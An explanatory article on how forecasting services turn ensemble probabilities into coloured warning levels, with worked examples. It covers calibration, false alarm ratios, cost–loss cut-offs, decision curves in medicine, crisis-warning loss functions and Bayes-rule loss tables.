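# Turning probability forecasts into warning levels: cut-offs, costs and calibration

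## How a probability forecast becomes a coloured warning

A warning level is one of a small set of ordered categories, often colours, that a forecasting service uses to tell people how serious a threat is and whether they should act. Weather services are the most familiar users, with scales such as green, yellow, amber and red. The colour is usually based on a probability. A forecaster cannot know how much rain will fall tomorrow, only a range of possible amounts, some more likely than others. To reduce that range to one colour, the service must decide two things that a weather model cannot determine: how much rain counts as an event worth warning about, and how probable that event must be before the service warns.

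### From model runs to a colour

A coloured warning starts from a predictive distribution, which gives the forecaster's probabilities for every possible value of a quantity, here the rain that falls on one town in one day. Weather services commonly estimate it from an ensemble, a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. The runs diverge over time, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of the user guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes an ensemble of 50 members with altered starting states and model physics, plus one unaltered control run. It says ECMWF produces this ensemble four times a day, looking up to 15 days ahead.

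Take an invented forecast from 50 such members. The service has decided that more than 30 mm of rain in a day is the event it cares about, so 30 mm is the severity threshold. In 14 of the 50 runs the town gets more than that. The exceedance probability, the chance that the rain passes the threshold, is then

P(rain > 30 mm) ≈ 14 / 50 = 28%.

ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* describes the same count. If 34% of members forecast at least 2 mm in 12 hours, the centre takes the probability of that event to be 34%.

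Finally, the service compares the 28% with a set of cut-offs, the probabilities at which it moves up a warning level. The cut-offs below are illustrative and not taken from any particular service.

| Probability of more than 30 mm | Level |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Green |
| 10% to below 25% | Yellow |
| 25% to below 50% | Amber |
| 50% or more | Red |

Since 28% lies between 25 and 50%, the town gets an amber warning.

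This result is uncertain because the ensemble is small. Each of the 50 members contributes two percentage points, so if 12 had passed 30 mm instead of 14, the probability would have been 24% and the warning yellow. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, the standard error of the 28% is about six points, twice the distance to the amber cut-off. An event that no member predicts can also still happen, and ECMWF suggests that a probability of 1 or 2% may suit such a case better than zero.

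The event must also be defined for a place and a period. In one of ECMWF's examples, the risk of more than 40 mm of rain in a day is 10% at Brussels Airport and 70% somewhere in Belgium. On the ladder above, the first would be yellow and the second red, although both describe the same weather. A longer period also raises the probability, so a 30% risk on each of three days may amount to 70% over all three.

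### How bad, and how sure

Public discussion often confuses the severity threshold with the cut-off, perhaps because people call both a "threshold". The severity threshold is the physical amount that defines the event, and the cut-off is the probability that sets how sure the forecaster must be that the event will happen. Suppose the invented ensemble has 41 members above 10 mm, 14 above 30 mm and 4 above 50 mm. If the ladder stays the same, each severity threshold gives a different colour.

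| Severity threshold | Members above it | Probability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 41 of 50 | 82% | Red |
| 30 mm | 14 of 50 | 28% | Amber |
| 50 mm | 4 of 50 | 8% | Green |

The service could also keep 30 mm and raise the amber cut-off from 25 to 30%, which would turn the amber warning yellow. Someone who hears only that "the threshold went up" cannot tell whether the service now ignores lighter rain or requires a higher probability of the same rain. Services choose severity thresholds based on what does damage, what is rare for the area, or, as ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* puts it, at what point the user has to act, but these considerations don't determine the probability cut-off.

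A complete warning rule includes both a severity threshold and a probability threshold. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give the example of a service that warns if and only if the probability of a wind gust above 90 km/h is at least 10%. They add that services historically put considerable effort into severity thresholds, and that probabilities became a major part of their warning rules only with the arrival of ensemble forecasts.

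American winter storm watches and warnings differ mainly in how certain forecasters are. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Winter Weather Products Specification* (2024), local forecast offices issue a winter storm watch when they are at least 50% confident that a storm will meet the local warning criteria, and a warning when they are at least 80% confident. The snowfall criteria are the same for both. News coverage can omit the difference in confidence. FOX Weather's *Winter Storm Warning criteria for US revamped by National Weather Service* explained both watches and warnings by the amount of snow in the forecast, so readers could not tell from it how the two differ.

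Besides the 80% rule, the instruction has a rule based on the middle of the forecast range, and the two can conflict. Where the local criterion is 6 inches, a forecast of 4 to 8 inches calls for a warning under the midpoint rule because its midpoint is 6. But a forecaster who thinks the total is equally likely to land above or below the midpoint is only about 50% confident of reaching 6 inches, which calls for a watch under the 80% rule. The National Weather Service describes its criteria as guidance rather than strict thresholds, and it lets forecasters warn for a smaller snowfall that arrives at rush hour or early in the season.

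Spain's weather agency, AEMET, separates the two quantities differently, using colour only for danger. Its annex of warning thresholds, *Umbrales y niveles de aviso* (2022), sets yellow, orange and red at winds of 50, 60 and 90 km/h on the Atlantic and Cantabrian coasts. AEMET's *Plan Nacional de Predicción y Vigilancia de Fenómenos Meteorológicos Adversos* (2025) puts the probability in a separate field of the same message. An orange wind warning in Spain therefore shows how strong the wind may be, unlike amber on the ladder above, which shows how likely a fixed amount of rain is. Other services take the colour from a grid that combines severity and likelihood, called the likelihood–impact matrix.

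### Checking the probabilities and the alerts

A 25% cut-off corresponds to an actual 25% chance of the event only if the forecaster's probabilities are calibrated. This means, for example, that the event should happen on about 30% of the occasions when the forecaster states 30%. Calibration can be checked by grouping past forecasts by their stated probability and counting the events in each group. The table shows these counts for 1,000 invented daily forecasts, with one group for each warning colour.

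| Stated probability | Level | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Green | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 15% | Yellow | 160 | 24 | 15% |
| 35% | Amber | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| 70% | Red | 40 | 26 | 65% |

This forecaster is well calibrated for mid-range probabilities and somewhat overconfident at both ends. This pattern is common. ECMWF warns that low forecast probabilities are often too low and high ones often too high, and recommends correcting them statistically.

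The event happened on 120 of the 1,000 days, so its base rate, or long-run frequency regardless of the forecast, is 12%. A forecaster who knew nothing else could state 12% every day and be perfectly calibrated, but on the illustrative ladder the town would then be under a yellow warning every day. A warning service therefore needs forecasts that are not only calibrated but also give higher probabilities on dangerous days than on safe ones.

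Once the service has issued its levels, it can compare them with what happened and count the results. Suppose "alert" means amber or red, so the cut-off is 25%. Each day then falls into one of four cells.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 61 hits | 79 false alarms | 140 |
| No alert | 59 misses | 801 correct negatives | 860 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Two ratios summarise the table. The probability of detection is the share of events that had an alert, hits / (hits + misses), or 61 / 120 = 0.51. The false alarm ratio is the share of alerts that no event followed, false alarms / (hits + false alarms), or 79 / 140 = 0.56. People easily confuse the false alarm ratio with the share of quiet days that had an alert, which is only 79 / 880 = 0.09 here.

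The same forecasts give quite different ratios at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Alerts | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 140 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Lowering the cut-off catches more events but produces more false alarms, and the forecaster's skill is the same in all three rows. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2022) reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year for a probability of detection of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4 for its fire weather warnings. The invented forecaster would meet the first target at a cut-off of 10% and the second at 50%, but could meet both at once only with better forecasts.

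A service's warning record can therefore change even if its forecasting does not. The meteorologist Harold Brooks examined American tornado warnings and found that the quality of the forecasts was fairly constant through most of the 1990s. Between the early and late 1990s, forecasters detected more tornadoes, and the false alarm ratio rose a little. In a passage quoted in Glahn (2005), Brooks attributes this difference to a shift in the threshold at which forecasters decided to warn.

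### Why services still issue categories

A service could simply publish the forecaster's probability, and some evidence favours doing so. American tornado warnings don't state a likelihood, and PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* summarises two experiments in which five formats with probabilities did better than the standard warning area without them. Gutiérrez Rubio (2026), writing from inside AEMET in *El sistema Meteoalerta de avisos meteorológicos*, argues that people need probabilities to understand that a forecast is uncertain, and that openness about uncertainty makes a warning more credible. A service need not abandon its levels to publish probabilities. Two of the five formats in the experiments used colour as well as probability, and AEMET already issues both together.

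Warning levels help people decide what to do. A school or a road crew can write a plan for three colours far more easily than for a hundred percentages. Taggart and colleagues note that some settings, including commercial alerts as well as public warnings, need a simple message or a clear trigger for action. The National Weather Service labels its winter watches "SET" and its warnings and advisories "GO". AEMET advises people to stay attentive at yellow, to be prepared at orange, and to take preventive measures and follow the authorities' instructions at red.

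AEMET's statute makes issuing warnings one of its essential functions, and other Spanish rules refer to the warning colours. FREMAP's *Buena practica preventiva Exposicion temperaturas elevadas*, a guide to working in high temperatures, reproduces a provision under which employers must adapt the work when a warning is orange or red and their other precautions do not protect their staff. The provision refers to the colour but not to the probability field. An employer's duty can therefore depend on the severity threshold that AEMET chose for orange, however likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

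Most services therefore use probabilities internally and categories in their public warnings. The American meteorologist Fred Sanders urged in 1963 that probability be recognised as "the proper internal language of forecasters", a phrase taken up in *Comparing probabilistic and dichotomous forecasts of hazardous events on a consistent basis* (Brooks, 2023). On this view, every forecast begins as a probability, even one that reaches the public as a plain yes or no, and the service has to translate it into categories.

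Turning a probability forecast into a warning level requires a rule, called a forecast directive. The term goes back to Murphy and Daan, who in 1985 assumed that forecasters receive a "directive" on the procedure to follow. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, revived the idea because forecasters often interpret a request for their "best prediction" differently. Some report the mean of their distribution, others the median, and others a deliberately high or low value because they fear one kind of error more. In the rainfall example, only 14 of 50 members pass 30 mm, so the median lies below 30 mm and a forecaster who goes by the median sees no reason to warn, while a colleague who applies the illustrative ladder to the same 50 runs issues amber. Taggart and Wilke make the same complaint about warning services with loosely defined criteria, where two forecasters who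 agree on every probability can still issue different levels.

A directive removes that disagreement. Under the rule "Issue amber or higher if the probability of more than 30 mm is at least 25%", the decision does not depend on the forecaster's temperament. Taggart and colleagues also express such rules in terms of quantiles. For the amber rule, the forecaster finds the rainfall amount that has a 75% chance of not being exceeded and checks whether it is above 30 mm. The two versions agree except in borderline cases.

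A directive guarantees consistency, but a service could apply a cut-off of 5% as consistently as one of 60%. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a city that cancels its New Year's Eve fireworks if the chance of a thunderstorm exceeds 60%. The organiser of a mountain race might well cancel at 10%, and Brooks notes that translation becomes harder when users differ in this way. A single user who knows the costs of a miss and of a false alarm can calculate a cut-off from them. A public service has to choose one set of cut-offs for everyone, and the 10, 25 and 50% that turned 14 model runs into an amber warning were chosen only for convenience.

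## Deriving one cut-off from the costs of misses and false alarms

For a single user, the calculation compares the expected costs of acting and of doing nothing at the forecast probability. Meteorologists call the simplest version the cost–loss model.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a contractor has an open excavation in the town from the rainfall example. Covers and pumps cost €10,000 a day and protect the site completely. Without them, more than 30 mm of rain does €100,000 of damage. Write C for the cost of protection, L for the loss and p for the probability of the rain. If the contractor acts, the bill is C whether or not the rain comes. If the contractor does nothing, the bill is L with probability p and zero otherwise, which averages pL. Acting is therefore cheaper when

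pL > C, or p > C / L.

The cost–loss ratio C/L is 0.1 here, so the contractor's cut-off is 10%.

| Probability of more than 30 mm | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €10,000 | €5,000 | Do nothing |
| 10% | €10,000 | €10,000 | Either |
| 30% | €10,000 | €30,000 | Act |

The rule often recommends action against something that will probably not happen. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering an alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs $600. The ratio is again 0.1, so the boy should have raised the alarm whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10% likely.

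The few cost–loss ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions are also low. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Anyone making these decisions who acted only when the event's probability was above 50% would act far too seldom.

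### Pricing the two mistakes

The C/L rule assumes that protection costs the same on wet and dry days and that it works completely. A more general rule starts from regret, the extra loss from a decision compared with the best decision available. Let F be the regret after a false alarm and M the regret after a miss. Acting carries an expected regret of (1 − p)F and not acting one of pM, so the user should act when pM exceeds (1 − p)F. Rearranged, this gives

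cut-off = F / (F + M).

For the contractor, F is €10,000, the price of unneeded covers. A miss leads to a €100,000 loss, but the contractor would have paid €10,000 for protection even with perfect foresight, so M is only €90,000. The cut-off is 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000), or 10%, as before. In symbols, the cut-off is C / (C + (L − C)) = C / L. Using the full loss as M, an easy mistake, lowers the contractor's cut-off only to 9%, but if protection cost €50,000, it would give 33% instead of the correct 50%.

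The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the regret from a miss to the regret from a false alarm. If that ratio is R, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + R).

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Taggart and colleagues assume that a miss costs α / (1 − α) times as much as a false alarm, which makes the cut-off 1 − α. In their example, α is 0.7, so a miss costs a little over twice as much as a false alarm and the service warns when the forecast probability reaches 30%.

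The formula can also be used in reverse to find what costs would justify an existing cut-off. American forecasters need 80% confidence to issue a winter storm warning. For a lone yes-or-no alert, that cut-off would make sense only if a false alarm were four times as bad as a miss, which seems unlikely for a dangerous storm. But the public may already have received a watch, which reduces the harm from a missing warning.

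Protection often prevents only part of the loss. Suppose the covers and pumps stop 60% of the damage. If it rains, the contractor loses €50,000 with protection (€10,000 for the protection and €40,000 in remaining damage) and €100,000 without it. M therefore falls to €50,000, and the cut-off rises to 10,000 / 60,000, or about 17%. Dividing the cost of protection by the €60,000 of damage it prevents gives the same answer, and Richardson derives this result for any table of four costs. If the equipment stopped only 20% of the damage, the cut-off would be 50%, and if it stopped less than 10%, it would never be worth using. The formula counts only the loss that an alert can avert, so a flood that would wreck a building whatever its owner did doesn't justify a low cut-off.

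### What a cut-off implies for false alarms

A cut-off of 10% does not mean that 90% of alerts will be false. That figure applies only to alerts issued at exactly 10%, and most alerts come at higher probabilities. If the forecasts are calibrated, events follow alerts as often as the stated probabilities imply, so

false alarm ratio = 1 − average probability of the alerts issued.

Roulston and Smith calculate the false alarm ratio, which they call the "false alarm rate", for forecast probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The probabilities that trigger alerts are then spread evenly between the cut-off and 1. Their average is (1 + cut-off) / 2, and the false alarm ratio is (1 − cut-off) / 2. At a cut-off of 10%, the ratio is 45%.

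Forecasts of rare events, by contrast, include many low probabilities and few high ones. Roulston and Smith represent them with an exponential curve, on which forecasts become rarer by the same factor with each equal step up in probability. The table applies the 10% cut-off to the even spread, to the 1,000 invented forecasts from the calibration table, and to an exponential curve with a base rate of 10%.

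| Forecasts | Average probability of the alerts | False alarm ratio if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| The 1,000 invented forecasts | 29% | 71% |
| Exponential, base rate 10% | 20% | 80% |

The invented forecaster's actual ratio was 72%, slightly above the 71% in the table because the highest probabilities were overconfident.

A 10% cut-off is correct for the contractor with all three forecasters, although one of them would be wrong nearly twice as often as another. A high false alarm ratio therefore doesn't prove that a cut-off is too low, because the event may just be hard to predict with confidence. But the calculation assumes that people keep responding to alerts after many false ones.

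### How much a forecast is worth to one user

The cost–loss model can also measure how much money a set of forecasts saves. Relative economic value compares the user's average expense with two benchmarks:

V = (E_base − E_forecast) / (E_base − E_perfect).

E_base is the expense of someone who knows only the base rate, o. That person can protect every time, at a cost of C, or never, at an average loss of oL, and chooses the cheaper policy. E_perfect is oC, the expense of protecting only when the event will happen. A value of 1 means the forecasts are as good as perfect ones, and 0 means they save nothing over the cheaper fixed policy. A negative value means using the forecasts costs more than that policy, so the user would do better to ignore them.

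In the 1,000 invented days the base rate was 12%. Protecting the excavation every day costs €10,000 a day, never protecting it costs €12,000, and perfect forecasts would bring the bill down to €1,200. The imperfect forecasts give these results:

| Cut-off | Days protected | Misses | Average daily cost | Relative economic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 35 | €6,500 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 140 | 59 | €7,300 | 0.31 |
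| 50% | 40 | 94 | €9,800 | 0.02 |

By waiting for even odds, the contractor would throw away almost all the benefit of the forecasts.

Other users of the same forecasts would get a different value, and the highest goes to those whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. A user with a lower ratio would otherwise protect every day. The forecasts can help that user only by sparing some cheap protection, and each miss is expensive by comparison. A user with a higher ratio would otherwise never protect, so the forecasts help only by averting losses, and each false alarm is expensive. Where the ratio equals the base rate, the two fixed policies cost the same and neither is a good substitute for a forecast. Setting C/L = o in the formula reduces it to

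V = H − F′,

where H is the probability of detection and F′ is the share of quiet days that had an alert. At the 10% cut-off the invented forecasts have H = 0.71 and F′ = 0.24, so a user with a cost–loss ratio of 0.12 gets a value of 0.46.

Richardson shows that a single forecast can benefit only a narrow range of users. When ECMWF's single forecast was used to predict more than 1 mm of rain in a day, five days ahead, users with cost-loss ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from the ensemble helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at a different cut-off. For more than 20 mm, which fell on about 2% of occasions, users with low ratios got nearly all the value.

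In *MW-Nowcast*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's rain forecasting model to predict radar images up to six hours ahead with an ensemble of four members. They calculated relative economic value for rain rates of at least 16 and 32 mm an hour, and compared the model with three others, including the leading generative model NowcastNet. In the American results for four and six hours ahead, MW-Nowcast had a positive value over a broad range of cost–loss ratios, while the other models' values were close to zero.

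This is good evidence that the model is better than its rivals, but a town could not count on the same savings. For each cost–loss ratio, Wang and colleagues report the value at the cut-off that worked best on the test cases, whereas a real user has to choose a cut-off beforehand. Four members can also give only five probabilities (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so a user with a ratio of 0.05 cannot tell a 5% risk from a 20% one. The test cases include a disproportionate number of severe storms, which raises the base rate above that of ordinary weather and therefore raises the cost–loss ratio at which value peaks.

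### The same rule in medicine

Richardson traces the cost–loss model to Anders Ångström's 1922 work on the effectiveness of weather warnings. Taggart and colleagues cite Thompson (1952), Murphy (1977) and Richardson (2000) as its classical statements. In these papers, Murphy compared the value of base rates, yes-or-no forecasts and probabilities to users with different cost–loss ratios, and Richardson applied relative economic value to the ECMWF ensemble.

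Doctors face the contractor's problem when they decide whether a patient's risk is high enough to justify treatment. Pauker and Kassirer published a solution, the therapeutic threshold, in 1975. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, derive it from the utilities of the four possible outcomes. The "profit" is what a sick patient gains from treatment, and the "loss" is what a healthy patient suffers from it. These correspond to M and F, so the doctor should treat when the risk exceeds loss / (loss + profit).

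Their example, taken from Gail and Pfeiffer, concerns colorectal cancer. A missed cancer scores −100, a cancer found early −11, and an unnecessary procedure −1 for the risk of bleeding or perforation. A healthy patient left alone scores 0. The profit is 89 and the loss is 1, so the cut-off is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin turned the threshold into a way of judging prediction models, called decision curve analysis. It uses a quantity called net benefit. For a cut-off t and N patients,

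net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

The factor t / (1 − t) is the weight given to a false positive relative to a true positive. At a cut-off of 10%, it is 1/9. Researchers compare the resulting net benefit with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one, the medical equivalents of always warning and never warning.

Net benefit and the cost–loss model measure the same saving in different units. At the 10% cut-off, the invented rain forecasts have 85 hits and 215 false alarms in 1,000 days, so their net benefit is 0.085 − 0.215 / 9 = 0.061. Protecting every day has a net benefit of 0.022, which is 0.039 lower. Multiplying that difference by the €90,000 that the contractor saves with each hit gives €3,500 a day, the same as the gap between the daily costs of €10,000 and €6,500 in the earlier calculation.

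Medical researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of cut-offs instead of calculating one. The reason, according to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, is that the balance between the two harms is subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. The range still needs a justification. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses cut-offs of 5, 10, 15 and 20% for bleeding after tonsil surgery, because they lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5% and below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. But the cut-off formula doesn't include the base rate. If closer observation is a small burden and a bleed is dangerous, the right cut-off could well be under 5%.

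### The same rule in banking-crisis warning

Economists who predict financial crises also turn probabilities into yes-or-no signals, and they have disagreed about how to state the costs. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, used data from 18 OECD countries to find indicators of asset price booms that go on to damage the economy. They ranked the indicators with a loss function, a formula that weighs missed crises against false alarms:

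θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of calm periods with a false alarm).

In 2013 Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed taking account of how often crises happen. This amounts to counting both errors as shares of all periods:

μ × (missed crises / all periods) + (1 − μ) × (false alarms / all periods).

A higher θ or μ means a stronger wish to avoid misses. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, work out the cut-off that each function implies. Sarlin's gives 1 − μ, which is F / (F + M) again. Alessi and Detken's gives

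(1 − θ)o / ((1 − θ)o + θ(1 − o)),

which depends on the base rate o. With equal weights, θ = 0.5, this cut-off is the base rate itself. If crises follow 12% of periods, a policymaker who picks "equal" weights will signal at 12%, and so treats one missed crisis as being as bad as seven false alarms. Equal weights in Sarlin's function give a cut-off of 50%.

Both functions can produce the same cut-offs. At a base rate of 12%, a 10% cut-off requires a μ of 0.90 or a θ of about 0.55. The disagreement is over whether a policymaker can more sensibly choose μ or θ. In *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) object that Sarlin's version is too sensitive to small changes in the preference and hard to use for policy. But the cost of missing one crisis doesn't depend on how common crises are, yet a fixed θ lowers the cut-off when they become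 rarer. Sarlin's version is therefore more natural for a policymaker who can estimate the cost of an individual miss or false alarm. Its measure of performance, relative usefulness, is also mathematically identical to relative economic value. With μ = 0.9, the invented rain forecasts score 0.40 on both.

Crisis researchers have often searched past data for the cut-off that would have produced the smallest loss. Sarlin and von Schweinitz compared this practice with setting the cut-off in advance from preferences alone. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 observations, the fitted cut-offs varied considerably even in the largest samples. The preset cut-offs did better on new data on average, but in only slightly more than half of the runs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The stronger argument for preset cut-offs is that they are stable, so policymakers know that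 a new signal reflects a change in the estimated risk rather than in the rule.

### Unknown costs, risk aversion and linked decisions

A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town cannot read both costs off an invoice, as the contractor could. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that losses include human suffering, but say that the model still requires a number for them. Simpson, James and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Analysis for Management of Natural Hazards*, point out that anyone who decides how much to do to protect lives is trading lives against costs, explicitly or not. They describe two methods, which are to convert every outcome to money or to keep several objectives and weight them. Neither method determines whose values should count, and they conclude that theory offers no acceptable way to reconcile competing values.

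A rough ratio may still be good enough. A small error in the cut-off does little harm because acting and not acting cost almost the same near it. If probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the right cut-off is c, a user who acts at t instead pays an extra L(t − c)² / 2 per forecast on average. For the contractor, using a cut-off of 15% instead of 10% would add an average of €125 a day, and using 50% would add €8,000. If a mayor can say only that a miss is between 10 and 30 times as bad as a false alarm, that still narrows the cut-off to between 3 and 9%.

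The C/L rule also assumes that the user cares only about average expense. A national road agency, which makes the same decision hundreds of times each winter, can reasonably do so. A small firm that one flood could bankrupt cannot. Suppose the contractor has €120,000 in reserve and would find each halving of that reserve equally painful, an attitude that economists represent with a logarithmic utility function. Paying for protection leaves €110,000, and an uninsured flood leaves €20,000. The two choices are then equally attractive at a probability of

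ln(120 / 110) / ln(120 / 20) = 4.9%,

about half the cut-off of a contractor who looks only at the average. Richardson thinks that most users are probably averse to risk in this way. He also describes how to find their cut-offs without pricing anything: ask at what probability of the loss they would be indifferent between paying for protection and taking the chance. The answer is the cut-off.

Finally, the model treats every forecast as a separate decision with the same costs. If the contractor's covers are still up from yesterday and keeping them up costs only €2,000, today's cut-off is 2% instead of 10%. If a better forecast will arrive before the covers have to go up, waiting may be better. Budgets can also link decisions. Taggart and colleagues mention a department that must spend its protection money by the end of the financial year or risk a funding cut, and they accept that it has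 good reason to keep adjusting its cut-off. The contractor may also have more than two choices. Moving only the machinery might cost €2,000 and save part of the loss, but choosing between that and protecting the whole site requires more than a single cut-off.

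## Choosing among several levels by expected loss

A user with more than two options can calculate the expected loss of each and choose the option with the smallest. Suppose the contractor can also move the machinery out of the excavation for €2,000, which prevents €40,000 of the €100,000 in damage. If p is again the probability of more than 30 mm of rain, the expected losses in thousands of euros are 100p for doing nothing, 2 + 60p for moving the machinery and 10 for protecting the whole site. Doing nothing is cheapest below 5%, moving the machinery between 5% and about 13%, and full protection above that. The old cut-off of 10% no longer applies, because at 10% moving the machinery is cheaper than either of the original choices.

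A warning service can choose among green, yellow, amber and red in the same way.

### The Bayes rule and the loss table

Decision theorists call this method the Bayes rule. For a warning service, it means issuing the level with the smallest expected loss, given the forecast. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, set the rule out for any number of levels and outcomes. For each level a, the service adds up over all outcomes x:

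expected loss of a = Σ L(a, x) × P(x | forecast).

P(x | forecast) is the probability of outcome x given the forecast, and L(a, x) is the loss if the service issues level a and outcome x then happens. A loss table lists L(a, x) for every combination of level and outcome. With four levels and four outcomes, it has 16 entries.

Economou and colleagues constructed the hypothetical table below for an "end-user", someone who receives rain warnings and acts on them. The units are arbitrary, and the worst result scores 100.

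| Level issued | Very low rain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 70 | 88 | 100 |
| Yellow | 4 | 38 | 46 | 52 |
| Amber | 12 | 28 | 31 | 34 |
| Red | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Take an invented forecast that gives very low rain a probability of 50%, low 20%, medium 10% and high 20%.

| Level | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 88 + 0.2 × 100 | 42.8 |
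| Yellow | 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 38 + 0.1 × 46 + 0.2 × 52 | 24.6 |
| Amber | 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 28 + 0.1 × 31 + 0.2 × 34 | 21.5 |
| Red | 25 whatever happens | 25.0 |

The end-user should get an amber warning. A service that chose the level for the most likely outcome would issue green, because very low rain is the most probable category. That rule minimises expected loss only if every wrong prediction causes the same loss, which is rarely true of warnings.

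### A loss table from five numbers

Few users could supply 16 consistent losses from scratch. Economou and colleagues therefore generate the table from a formula that adds the cost of protection to the damage that still occurs:

L(a, x) = C(a) + R(a) × D(x).

The warning level a runs from 0 for green to 1 for red, in steps of one third, and the rain category x runs from 0 to 1 in the same way. The three parts are

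C(a) = c × a^γc, R(a) = l × (1 − a^γl), D(x) = x^γd.

The parameter c is the greatest cost of protection, and l is the greatest damage. The other three parameters determine how fast the cost of protection rises with the warning level (γc), how fast damage falls as the level rises (γl), and how fast damage rises with the rain (γd).

The end-user table uses c = 25, l = 100, γc = 1.74, γl = 0.60 and γd = 0.32. For a yellow warning before high rain, protection costs 25 × (1/3)^1.74, or about 4, and the remaining damage is 100 × (1 − (1/3)^0.60), or about 48, which gives the total of 52 in the table. The best level depends on c and l only through their ratio, so a user can fix l at 100 and choose the other four numbers. With two levels and two outcomes, the formula reduces to the cost–loss model, with a cost–loss ratio of c / l.

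Economou and colleagues chose these values to match their own beliefs about a typical user, and so that small changes would not alter the resulting warnings. Some of the implications are open to dispute. Because γd is small, "low" rain does 70% as much damage as "high" rain when there is no warning. In the formula, a red warning also prevents all damage, so the red row is 25 throughout. If red left 10% of the damage, its loss under high rain would be 35, against 34 for amber. Red would also have a higher loss than amber in every other category, so the service should never issue it.

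### Where the cut-offs fall

Probabilities for four categories cannot be reduced to one cut-off per level. If only two outcomes were possible, very low rain and high rain, the cut-offs could be stated in terms of p, the probability of high rain. This simplification is for illustration and is not from the study.

| Level | Expected loss for the end-user | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 100p | Below 8% |
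| Yellow | 4 + 48p | 8 to 31% |
| Amber | 12 + 22p | 31 to 59% |
| Red | 25 | Above 59% |

Each cut-off comes from applying F / (F + M) to one step up the scale. Moving from green to yellow adds 4 to the loss if the rain stays very low and reduces it by 48 if the rain is high, so the cut-off is 4 / 52, or 8%. Moving from yellow to amber adds 8 or reduces the loss by 18, which gives 31%. The last step adds 13 or reduces the loss by only 9, which gives 59%. The cut-offs rise because each step adds more loss than the one before and prevents less.

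Economou and colleagues made a second table for the forecaster, whose losses are embarrassment and damaged reputation rather than wet carpets.

| Level issued | Very low rain | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Amber | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Green | 0 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

A red warning before very low rain gives the forecaster a loss of 70 and the end-user a loss of 25. In the two-outcome case, the forecaster's expected losses are 100p for green, 20 + 50p for yellow, 50 − 40p for amber and 70 − 70p for red. Amber becomes better than green when p is about 36%, and red becomes better than amber at about 67%. Yellow is never the best choice, because it is better than green only when p is above 40%, and amber is already better than yellow from 33%.

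Yellow can again be the best choice when intermediate outcomes are possible. For the earlier forecast of 50, 20, 10 and 20%, the forecaster's expected losses are 29 for green, 25 for yellow, 29 for amber and 45 for red. Yellow therefore has the lowest expected loss under the forecaster's table, whereas amber has the lowest under the end-user's. Economou and colleagues warn that forecasters may adjust their warnings to suit their own losses unless a service states its users' losses.

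Loss tables had just as much influence in a later application to aviation. Harvey, Western and colleagues, in *Can decision theory help end-users take the appropriate action in an emergency?*, simulated the ash cloud from the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, a Russian volcano, with an ensemble of 1,000 members. At one point over the North Pacific, 48% of members had almost no ash, 14% a low concentration and 32% a high one. They tried three hypothetical loss tables:

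| Loss table | Best action at that point | Area needing some action | Share of that area at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every wrong action costs the same | Fly as normal | 1.71 million km² | 38% |
| Loss grows with the size of the error, in either direction | Load extra fuel and check the engines | 2.85 million km² | 1% |
| As above, but unneeded precautions cost a tenth as much | Cancel the flight | 5.60 million km² | 43% |

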